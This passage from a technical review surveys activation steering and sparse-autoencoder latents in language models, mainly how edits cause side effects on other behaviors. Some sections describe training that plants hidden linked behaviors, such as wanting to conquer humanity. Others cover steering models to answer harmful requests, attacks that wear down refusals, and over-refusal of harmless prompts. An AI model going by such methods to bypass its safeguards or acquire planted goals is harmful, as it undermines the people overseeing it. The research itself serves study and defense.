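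A latent's effect can also vary between prompts because of its function. A latent that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. When Hoang and colleagues ablated nine such latents together in a word-matching task, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. Ablating nine other latents that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 94% on average. The nine copying latents mattered for the task, even though few latents of this kind had a consistent effect on the logits.

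Rounding errors may have exaggerated the inconsistency in both experiments. Hoang and colleagues kept every effect larger than 10⁻¹², but their validation runs used a number format with only two or three significant digits, so the direction of a very small effect could be mostly noise. In Duan's experiment, steering typically changed each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 logits by only about 0.07, so rounding could matter too if the model ran at low precision.

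Still, the prediction that a latent has the same effects in every context clearly fails for many changes in output. A dictionary contains one fixed direction for each latent, so the overlap between directions can predict at most one pattern of effects per latent. When the effects depend on context, someone planning an edit also has to know how the later layers respond in the contexts where the edit will be used.

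### Correlated activations and gradients

Researchers often choose a latent because it fires when the model behaves in a certain way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tests whether this correlation also predicts the effect of an edit. The experiments cover four models, including three of Duan's, and eleven tasks, such as arithmetic and recalling capital cities. The output F is the log-probability of the correct answer.

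One prediction comes from a regression of F on the activations along the latent's direction at the final token. The other uses the gradient of F. If an edit adds Δ(h) to the activation h, the paper defines its attribution as

attribution = average of Δ(h)·∇F(h)

For steering, this is α times the inner product of d_j with the average gradient, which takes the place of the readout.

Regression can mispredict the effect of an edit even with perfect data. Suppose two coordinates of h always have the same value in ordinary text, and later layers use only the second. A regression on the first coordinate would predict the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. But editing only the first coordinate would have no effect.

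*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves more generally that ordinary prompts reveal an edit's effect only if the edit stays within the directions in which the prompts' activations vary. If it moves outside them, many functions fit the same data but give the edit different effects, possibly with opposite signs. The experiments grouped prompts by task, answer and length, which left at most 11 per group. The activations in each group therefore varied in at most ten dimensions, and almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside them.

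For latents chosen by the size of their regression coefficient, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of a small steering edit. The attribution matched the effect almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.00 in all four models. The definition of a derivative nearly guarantees this match for steps this small, so it mainly confirms that the calculation works.

The paper also reports ablations of single latents. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for regression. But regression predicts exactly zero if a latent never fires at the final token, and the paper counts this as a wrong sign, so some of regression's errors are missing predictions.

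Larger edits are a better test of the gradient. At steering strengths comparable to the latent's maximum activation, the attribution still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, the actual effect usually differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. Gradients can therefore help predict the effects of moderate edits, but they may not predict the effects of the extreme clamps used in some demonstrations.

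The difference also affects which latent a researcher would choose. The paper considered 28 combinations of model and task, each with a list of candidate latents, and steered at about the maximum activation. The attribution ranked the latent with the largest effect first in 16 combinations, the regression coefficient did so in one, and a more sophisticated importance score did so in three. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the importance score ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The example was chosen after the results were known, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

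These experiments measured effects on the correct answer, but the same calculation could estimate side effects on other outputs. For each output to be protected, one backward pass gives the gradient on a given prompt. The gradient's inner product with each latent's dictionary direction estimates the effect of steering along that latent. Besides the dictionary, this requires a list of outputs to protect and prompts like those the model will receive.

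### Learning the effects of steering

A researcher can also measure the effects of many edits and learn to predict the effects of new ones. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this for Gemma 2 2B. They generated text with and without steering, fed both sets back into the unmodified model, and compared the average activation of each of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary.

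Steering along some latents mainly increased the activity of other latents. For example, one latent fired on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering along it made the model write the digits of years, and the latent itself was not among the ten whose activity increased most. The effect makes sense because a year often follows a day and a month, but there is little reason to expect the overlap between two directions to encode that order.

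Chalnev and colleagues then measured the effects of 50,000 decoder directions from a wider dictionary and fitted a linear model to them:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, ŷ is the predicted change in every latent, and b is the part that does not depend on which vector they add. To target latent t, they combine its column m_t of the matrix M with a correction for b:

s = m_t/‖m_t‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

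The method is called SAE-Targeted Steering. Among vectors of a given length, the one in the direction m_t has the largest predicted effect on latent t. The formula has no explicit penalty for changing other latents. But each vector in the training data was scaled to raise the model's prediction loss by 0.5. A vector that disrupted the model more at the same strength was therefore scaled down, and appeared to have a smaller effect on the target.

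The method was tested on nine topics, such as weddings and London. GPT-4o-mini rated whether the text discussed the topic and whether it was coherent. The score is the product of these two ratings, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the average score at the best steering strength for each topic.

| Steering vector for Gemma 2 2B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Latent's own decoder direction | 0.129 |
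| Difference between average activations on positive and negative prompts | 0.217 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 |
| Rotated decoder direction | 0.312 |
| Direct solution for changing only the target | 0.120 |

Rotating the decoder directions is a useful test of the role of overlap because a rotation leaves the overlap between every pair unchanged. Chalnev and colleagues learned a single rotation from the measured effects, applied it to the decoder directions, and subtracted the same correction for b. The average score more than doubled, though the correction for b changes the overlaps and may account for part of the gain. The result still fits the view that the best direction for producing a feature can differ from its decoder direction.

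The last row of the table uses the pseudoinverse of M to find a vector that raises the target and changes everything else as little as possible. Its poor score is a reason for caution about trying to cancel every predicted side effect. No vector with 2,304 dimensions can control all 16,384 latents independently, and the pseudoinverse solution can amplify small errors in M.

Chalnev and colleagues also found that latents with similar effects often lack similar decoder directions. Starting from a wedding latent in an earlier Gemma model, they searched for related latents in two ways, by similarity of effect and by overlap in decoder direction. Searching by effect turned up latents for ceremonies, venues and newlyweds that searching by overlap had missed. The evidence is only suggestive, because they judged by hand which latents were related.

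In the larger Gemma 2 9B, SAE-Targeted Steering still had the highest average score (0.338, versus 0.253 for steering with the difference between prompts), but the simpler prompt-difference method beat it on four of the nine topics. The test measured success and coherence, so it does not show whether SAE-Targeted Steering left more of the other latents unchanged.

Later work also chooses among a dictionary's existing latents by their measured effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, amplify each latent and measure the change in the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens. They steer with the latents that cause a large change in either direction. This raised steering scores by an average of 53% over an earlier method that also chose latents by their effect on the output.

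Wang and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models and scored each one's interpretability by how well a language model could predict when a latent fires from a description of it. The steering score combined the presence of the intended concept, fluency, and instruction following. The more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders and absent in those with more than 500 active latents per token. The relationship also disappeared once they selected the latents with large effects on the output. A clear description of when a latent fires is therefore weak evidence that steering with it will work well.

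## Side effects measured across whole behaviors

Several research groups have steered models toward one behavior, such as empathy or conciseness, and then scored the responses for many other behaviors. Their results come closest to what users would notice, but they steered with difference-of-means directions rather than single latents. They computed each direction by running the model on prompts that express a behavior and on prompts that suppress it, averaging the activations for each set of prompts, and subtracting one average from the other.

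Adding such a direction to the residual stream is the same operation as steering along a latent, so the predictions about size, symmetry and orthogonality still apply. The predictions about crowding and thresholds apply less directly, because they concern latents in a dictionary. A difference-of-means direction contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of prompts. If the empathetic prompts call for longer answers, the direction for empathy will include some of the direction for length. Its side effects are therefore probably broader than a single latent's, and rates measured this way do not estimate rates for latents. Comparable measurements for latents are scarce. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, steers personality through latents but leaves the effects on other traits to future work.

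### Side effects among 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviors in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. The behaviors range from asking clarifying questions to writing secure code and detecting harmful intent. Each steering direction came from about 50 pairs of prompts, and the researchers added it at one middle layer, at every token. They recorded the results in a cross-effect matrix M, whose entry M_ij describes how steering toward behavior i changes behavior j. They computed it in four steps:

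1. Find the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stays coherent.
2. Generate four responses at each of five strengths in that range, for each of 96 prompts.
3. Have another model, Gemma 4 31B, score every response on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the score for behavior j against the steering strength, and average the slopes over all prompts.

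Multiplying M_ij by the width of the range gives the total change in score. The matrix for each model required about 128,000 responses. Some directions did not reliably change the behavior they were meant to change, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable directions for the three models. Behaviors without a usable direction still counted as possible side effects.

The effect was statistically significant for 33% of the pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen. On average, steering toward one behavior changed 22 to 33 others. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were as large as an intended effect. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control was small, but its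 result fits the overlap account, since a random direction hardly overlaps with any readout.

The scores also changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength, as the size prediction implies. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised the explained variance by a median of only 6 to 8 percentage points. These results cover only strengths at which the text stays coherent, so they provide little evidence about extreme clamps.

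### A few shared patterns

One pattern, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering that increases initiative also tends to add examples and explanations and produce fewer concise answers. After putting all the behaviors on the same scale, Ong and colleagues found that the matrices had fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the entries.

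A shortage of dimensions cannot explain this, because 67 directions could all be orthogonal in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. Similar definitions do not explain it either, because the largest shared pattern in the same 67 scores covered only 9–10% of the variance in responses without steering. Changes in response length explained at most 19% of the measured effects. Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects came mostly from patterns other than the main one.

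The size of a side effect depended more on the affected behavior, which alone explained 34–49% of the variation, than on the steered behavior, which alone explained 5–15%. One reason may be that some behaviors have little room to increase, which the overlap between directions does not measure. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered two models toward 53 traits. In the smaller model, steering raised the score for hyperbole by an average of 42 points but barely changed the score for respectfulness, which the model already showed by default.

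### Effects with opposite signs

The symmetry prediction fails. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18–26% did so with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These reversals are unlikely to be noise, because when Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half at random, both effects kept their signs in both halves for 95–100% of these pairs. Differences in steering strength cannot explain the reversals either, because steering harder in the same direction changes the size of a linear effect but not its sign.

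No symmetric measure of similarity can predict both effects in such a pair. Cosine similarity is the same for v_i and v_j in either order, so it makes the same prediction for M_ij and M_ji and must get at least one sign wrong. Linear readouts can give the two effects different signs. Suppose two steering directions are v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and later layers detect the behaviors with the readouts r_1 = (1, −1) and r_2 = (0.6, 0.8).

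| Edit at strength 1 | Change in behavior 1 | Change in behavior 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steer along v_1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Steer along v_2 | −0.2 | +1 |

Both edits increase their own behavior, but their side effects have opposite signs. The reversals are therefore compatible with a fully linear model, and they rule out only the assumption that later layers detect every behavior along the same direction that steers it.

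But asymmetry is not the main reason similarity predicts side effects poorly. A symmetric measure could still get the sign right for 87–91% of the effects in these pairs. It could also match the average of M_ij and M_ji, which would miss each effect by only half the difference between them. The squared half-differences make up 35–41% of the total squared size of the effects in the three matrices, so a perfect symmetric measure could explain roughly 60% of that total, far more than actual measures do.

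### What similarity explains

Ong and colleagues fitted a line to predict side effects from the similarity between directions, then tested it on behaviors left out of the fit. The table shows the share of variance it explained with ordinary cosine similarity and with the best of several variants.

| Model | Cosine | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6% | 21% (whitened) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 23% (whitened) |
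| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 19% (ordinary cosine) |

Whitening rescales the activation space so that ordinary activations vary about equally in every direction, which changes the angles between steering directions. It helped in both Gemma models but not in Qwen. Removing a component that all the steering directions share raised the explained variance for ordinary cosine from 1% to 23% in Gemma 3 12B but lowered it from 19% to 3% in Qwen. Overlap therefore carries some information, but someone planning an edit would not know which version of the overlap measure to use without measuring side effects first.

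A common safety check is to measure the cosine between a steering direction and the model's refusal direction, and to take a low value as a sign that steering will have little effect on refusal. In these data, the cosine had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect on refusal in all three models (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11). Given the error ranges, any positive relationship would be weak at most.

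Nearly parallel directions make nearly the same edit, so they should usually have similar side effects. To predict the effects of a new direction, Ong and colleagues copied the measured effects of the most similar direction they had already tested. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.47 to 0.52, higher than for any method that used no measured side effects. However, Chalnev and colleagues found latents that had similar effects despite dissimilar decoder directions.

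### Forecasting from ordinary text

Copying from a neighbor requires a matrix that someone has already measured. Ong and colleagues also developed a forecast that uses only text generated without steering. From between 1,288 and 2,039 such responses per model, they learned two things:

- A linear probe r_j for each behavior, which predicts the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the steering layer.
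- A matrix W, which predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the steering layer.

The forecast for the effect of steering toward behavior i on behavior j is

M̂_ij = ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩

This equals v_i·(Wᵀr_j), so Wᵀr_j estimates the readout at the steering layer. Since Wᵀr_j need not equal v_j, the forecasts for M_ij and M_ji can have different signs.

The matrix W resembles an average Jacobian, but it is fitted by regression on ordinary activations rather than computed from derivatives. The tests on single latents showed that such a regression can mispredict the effects of edits that move activations in directions where they do not normally vary. Penalizing large weights in W limits this problem. The best forecasts came from a stronger penalty than the one that best predicted later activations.

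To test the forecast, the researchers left out one steered behavior at a time and ranked its predicted effects on the others. They included only behaviors that the probes could detect reliably, which left 42, 37 and 46 in the three models. The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of v_i and v_j | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
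| Whitened cosine | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without W, using v_i and r_j | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Forecast ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩ | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast did better than either cosine in all three models. When the researchers instead left out one affected behavior at a time, the forecast's correlations were 0.27 to 0.37, and in the Gemma models it did no better than whitened cosine. The tuning of W also matters, since an earlier version with a fixed penalty did worse than the simpler probe method on Gemma 3 12B.

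The sign of a side effect may matter more than its rank to someone deciding whether to steer. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% right on the same test, and its differences from the forecast were too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast's clearest practical advantage is its wider coverage, because it requires only a probe for the affected behavior, while cosine requires a working steering direction.

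The forecast is less useful for finding the largest side effects. The top tenth of its predictions contained only about a fifth of them. A simple list of the behaviors that steering usually changes most did better, although making that list also requires measured side effects.

Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Replacing Wv_i with the actual change in activations after steering helped in Gemma 3 12B but made little difference in the other two models. Refitting the readouts to the measured side effects of other directions, and combining them with the actual activation changes, raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70. Linear readouts can therefore account for much of the pattern, but the readouts that detect a behavior in ordinary text are not the best predictors of how steering changes it.

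### Orthogonal personality directions

Steering personality traits directly tests the orthogonality prediction. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) computed steering directions for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. Some directions overlapped by more than 0.5. The researchers reduced the overlaps in five ways, including replacing the directions with the closest exactly orthogonal set. They then steered the models toward and away from each trait, asked them questions from a personality questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers for all five traits from 1 to 5.

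The table averages their results over the five steered traits. Each figure is the difference in rating between steering toward a trait and steering away from it.

| Model and directions | Change in the intended trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B, original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B, orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

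Making the directions orthogonal hardly reduced the side effects. In Llama, steering toward openness still lowered neuroticism by 3.0 points, slightly more than it raised openness (2.9). Fluency also fell. For answers steered toward extraversion, it dropped from 4.9 to 3.8 under one of the milder methods, although the 4.9 comes from the group's earlier paper.

The test is weaker than it looks, because the method makes the steering directions orthogonal to one another but not to the model's readouts. If later layers read each trait along its original direction, steering one trait can still affect the others. Bhandari and colleagues report that the orthogonal directions retained 0.83 to 0.94 of the original signal. If these figures are cosines, the rest of each original direction must lie along the other four new ones, with overlaps of about 0.17 to 0.28 if it is spread evenly. So even if the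 overlap account were correct, side effects should shrink but not vanish. The small reductions are still hard to reconcile with that account, given how large the original overlaps were.

The published averages also appear to rest on only eight to ten questions per trait, and a judge may rate an answer that sounds cheerful and cooperative highly on several traits at once. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) view orthogonalization more favorably in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. They blame interference between vectors for failures to control several traits at once, and make the vectors orthogonal as part of their solution. Removing overlap may help combine several edits even if it does not make each edit selective.

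### Side effects created by training

Personality traits are related in human writing, so a model has reason to connect them. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created connections between behaviors that have nothing to do with each other. They invented three characters, each with two behaviors:

- Acaciawl prefers owls and acacia trees.
- Quanquer is interested in quantum research and wants to conquer humanity.
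- Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

For each of three characters, researchers trained models on 1,000 documents that describe two behaviors, such as a preference for owls and a preference for acacias, mixed with about the same amount of ordinary web text. This training alone did not make the models show the second behavior. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that show only the first behavior. The second behavior now appeared in 23–93% of responses, across the three characters and two models (Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20B). Models not trained on the documents never showed it.

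The link was fairly specific. When the researchers trained Qwen on a similar behavior that the documents did not mention, such as a preference for cats, the linked behavior appeared in at most 10% of responses. Links could also form a chain. A model trained to prefer owls, and also trained on additional documents that connected acacias with the city of Gumi, always named Gumi as its favorite city, although no document had linked owls with Gumi.

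Steering could trigger these links without the question-and-answer training. Hahm and colleagues computed a direction for each behavior in the document-trained Qwen model and steered toward the first behavior in a linked pair, such as the preference for owls. They then subtracted that direction's component along the linked behavior's direction, making the two orthogonal, and steered again.

| Character | Linked behavior, original direction | Linked behavior, overlap removed |
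|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | 70% | 60% |

These rates are the highest across all the layers and strengths tested, so they do not show what a typical edit would do. With ten questions per setting, a single answer changes a rate by ten percentage points. But steering a model that had not read the documents never produced the linked behavior at any layer or strength, so choosing the best setting cannot explain the difference between the two models.

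The subtraction removes the edit's overlap with a direction that steers the linked behavior, but later layers may read out a different direction. The experiment therefore does not rule out every linear explanation. It does show that an edit can strongly affect a behavior even when the edit is orthogonal to that behavior's steering direction, and that the training data can create this side effect.

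Some links may work in only one direction. Training the model to prefer acacias also made it prefer owls, and training it to want to conquer humanity brought out the interest in quantum research. But training it to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a rubber duck. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers, which were written in an ordinary style, may have discouraged it from talking that way.

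### Reducing side effects

If some directions are more costly to disturb than others, an edit can avoid them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, replace the activation h with a new activation x of the same length that has a chosen cosine with the steering direction. Many vectors satisfy this condition, and their method, COAST, looks for the one that minimizes

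(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Changes are therefore costly in directions where activations are usually large. If every direction were equally costly, the best choice would be to rotate h straight toward the steering direction, an older method called Slerp.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering models to answer harmful requests, then measured accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks. When the steering was equally successful, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition of the steering vector. Comparing COAST with Slerp shows how much of this benefit comes from Σ.

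| Model | Harmful requests answered, Slerp vs. COAST | Accuracy, Slerp vs. COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% vs. 52.1% | 66.0% vs. 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% vs. 54.8% | 60.1% vs. 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% vs. 6.9% | 71.4% vs. 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% vs. 19.5% | 71.9% vs. 72.2% |

The two methods performed almost equally, so most of the improvement over plain addition probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed. In Qwen2.5 14B, the damage score also had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark. But the edits varied in strength, and stronger edits cause more damage by both measures. The matrix Σ reflects how much the model uses each direction in ordinary text, which may differ from how strongly later layers respond to that direction.

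Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on three models, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas such as hallucination, bias, social behavior and reasoning. They define entanglement as the root-mean-square change in scores on all the datasets outside the area they steered. Entanglement was below 2 percentage points for reasoning but much higher for social behaviors such as sycophancy. Edits meant to reduce hallucination also shifted political views, to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B.

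Siu and colleagues' conditional version of steering applies the edit only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. When they steered models to stop refusing, this was as effective as the strongest edits and caused about as little entanglement as much more cautious ones. It worked less well for bias, where too many prompts met the condition. Conditional steering doesn't change the direction or any of its overlaps, so it reduces side effects by skipping the edit on most prompts. Siu and colleagues mention superposition as a possible cause of entanglement but did not test this.

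### Model judges

Most of these behavioral scores come from other language models, which can make side effects look larger or smaller than they are. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which used GPT-4.1 as a judge, warns that a judge may give higher scores to exaggerated responses because the intended trait is easier to detect in them. A judge can also fail to distinguish related behaviors. If it gives any long answer a high score for both initiative and thoroughness, an edit that only makes answers longer will appear to change both.

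Ong and colleagues checked their main judge against a model from another family, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement with a person was weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviors by correcting drafts written by a language model, without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the target of 0.70 for only four behaviors. The high agreement between the two models could therefore partly reflect shared biases.

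The evidence is stronger where the behavior is easy to recognize or the scoring needs no judge. It is easy to tell whether a response names the acacia as its favorite tree, and the pattern Hahm and colleagues found in their training experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge also held with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Nguyen and colleagues measured lost abilities with standard benchmarks, and Siu and colleagues scored several of their datasets by matching multiple-choice answers. The personality results depend most on the judge, because GPT-4o-mini was the only one used and even people find the traits hard to tell apart.

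## Edits aimed at bias, refusal, hazardous knowledge and spurious cues

Researchers have used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender, make a model refuse more harmful requests, reduce social bias, and remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Hardly any of them measured how much the edited latents overlapped with anything else, so we have to infer the cause of a side effect from its pattern. Four causes are plausible:

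- Interference from overlap should change particular features, roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit.
- Absorption should make an edit to a general latent miss some cases, and an edit to a specific latent remove too much.
- Excessive strength should damage the model in much the same way whichever latent is edited.
- A wrong label should show up in the target behavior, which may not change or may change in the wrong direction.

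### A gender cue in a profession classifier

The clearest success is SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender more often than their profession.

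To find the latents responsible, Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much ablating each one would change the classifier's output, which produced a list of 67. They looked at the texts on which each latent fired and the tokens it promoted, judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, and ablated them. They did not use any labeled examples that separate gender from profession.

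| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy (ideal: 50%) | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The neurons are a demanding control because the researchers chose them using the balanced data, yet they still did worse than the latents. A general loss of information is also unlikely to explain the result for latents, since ablating 55 arbitrary ones would probably not raise profession accuracy by 27 points while reducing gender accuracy almost to chance.

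The method avoids some problems that affect other edits. Choosing latents by their estimated effect can find one that has absorbed part of the gender direction, such as a latent for a first name, which a search for "gender" in the labels would miss. Ablation also changes nothing where a latent is inactive. But Marks and colleagues measured only one output, the classifier's decision, so the edit could have had undetected side effects on the rest of the model's behavior. They did not report the overlap between the latents they removed and those they kept. Retraining raised profession accuracy by 4.6 points, perhaps because the ablation had damaged some information about profession, or because the original classifier had given that information too little weight.

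The task may also be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task cannot validate SHIFT, because latents for specific tokens are enough to solve it. Biographies reveal gender largely through words like "she" and "his". Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that ablating latents can remove a more abstract cue.

Later work has mostly used SHIFT as a test of dictionaries. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the choice of latents and scores the result as

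(A_ablated − A_original)/(A_oracle − A_original)

where each A is accuracy on balanced data and the oracle is a classifier trained on such data. By this formula, the original experiment scores 0.86 before retraining. SAEBench includes a similar test, with the reliability problems that Chanin found. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with dictionaries specialized for rare concepts and reports a further 1.7% gain in profession accuracy. The specialized dictionaries contained latents for some of what had previously been in the error term, where no ablation could reach it.

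SHIFT depends on people judging latents correctly, and an older experiment shows the risk of misjudging features. In *FIND* (2020), people looked at word clouds for the internal features of text classifiers and disabled features that seemed irrelevant. This reduced gender bias in a classifier of biographies but increased it on two datasets of abusive comments. The word clouds may have described some features inaccurately, and many features responded to both abuse and gender. When one annotator instead disabled every feature that involved gender words, an average of 18 out of 30, bias fell on both datasets by almost every measure.

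### Strengthening refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They used a dictionary of 24,576 latents for the residual stream after the sixth layer. They collected the latents that fired while the model refused one harmful request, clamped each to a high value, and kept the one that increased refusals most consistently. The table compares clamping this latent with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety before answering.

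| Edit | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | Math problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the latent increased refusals much more than the system prompt did, but it also lowered accuracy on questions unrelated to safety. The system prompt hardly affected accuracy. Because the two edits raised refusals by different amounts, the table doesn't show which would lower accuracy more at the same refusal rate. In long conversations designed to wear down the model's refusals, the system prompt worked slightly better than even the stronger clamp. Attackers succeeded 29% of the time with the prompt and 33% with the clamp, compared with 56% with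 neither.

Refusing more harmless prompts is arguably the intended effect applied too widely. Refusals don't explain the lower benchmark scores, because O'Brien and colleagues found none among the benchmark answers. The steered model picked answer C on MMLU far more often than any other letter, and its accuracy fell in every category, including math.

An excessively strong edit fits these results best. Where the latent is normally inactive, raising the clamp from 10 to 12 makes the edit only 20% stronger, but the loss on MMLU roughly tripled, from 10 to 33 points, and the loss on GSM8K grew from 13 to 47. If interference changes readouts in proportion to the edit's strength, it would not by itself cause such a steep decline, although accuracy can drop suddenly once many readouts are close to a decision boundary.

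O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a latent for philosophy, and accuracy fell even further in some cases, so the damage is not specific to refusal. They saw a similar tradeoff in Llama 3.1 8B, where clamping a refusal latent to 2.5 raised the share of harmful prompts refused from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

But strength may not be the whole explanation. In the tests on 67 behaviors, even strong steering in random directions had little effect. If the same were true in Phi-3 Mini, the direction of the refusal latent would matter as well as the size of the edit. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure overlap and describe their results as purely observational, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. Clamping several random directions of the same length would help to separate them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is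 unsure whether a prompt is safe, which would leave most ordinary prompts unsteered. Siu and colleagues tested a similar form of conditional steering.

### Social and political bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) studied 29 latents related to social bias, political views and neutrality, from the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered the model with each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and tested the model's general abilities and its answers to multiple-choice questions about bias and politics.

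General abilities stayed about the same at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 latents, which surprised the researchers. If the damage came mainly from each latent's overlap with its neighbors, we would expect crowded latents to have a narrower usable range than isolated ones. The shared range is more consistent with damage from excessive strength, although nine strengths are too few to detect small differences.

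Side effects also appeared within the usable range of steering strengths, where excessive strength is a less convincing explanation. Increasing the strength of the latent labeled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The rise in the gender bias score seemed to contradict the label, probably because of how the latents were labeled. An automated method labeled them by the texts on which they fire, which does not show whether steering with them will increase or decrease bias.

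The effect on age bias is harder to explain. The latent may represent stereotypes in general, or its direction may overlap with a direction for age. The dictionary contained two latents related to ageism, so the researchers could have calculated the overlap, but they did not report it.

Steering with a latent for opposition to abortion made the model choose more anti-abortion answers, but also more anti-immigration answers. It changed the immigration answers more than a latent about immigrants taking jobs did (21.6% vs. 3.9%). In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) report a control in which they instead told the model to hold a certain view on abortion. The table shows the changes in percentage points, assuming the published steering percentages are in that unit.

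| Change | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Latent steered from −5 to 5 | +50 | +22 |
| Prompt changed from generally for abortion rights to generally against | +70 | +35 |
| Prompt changed from strongly for abortion rights to strongly against | +55 | +8 |

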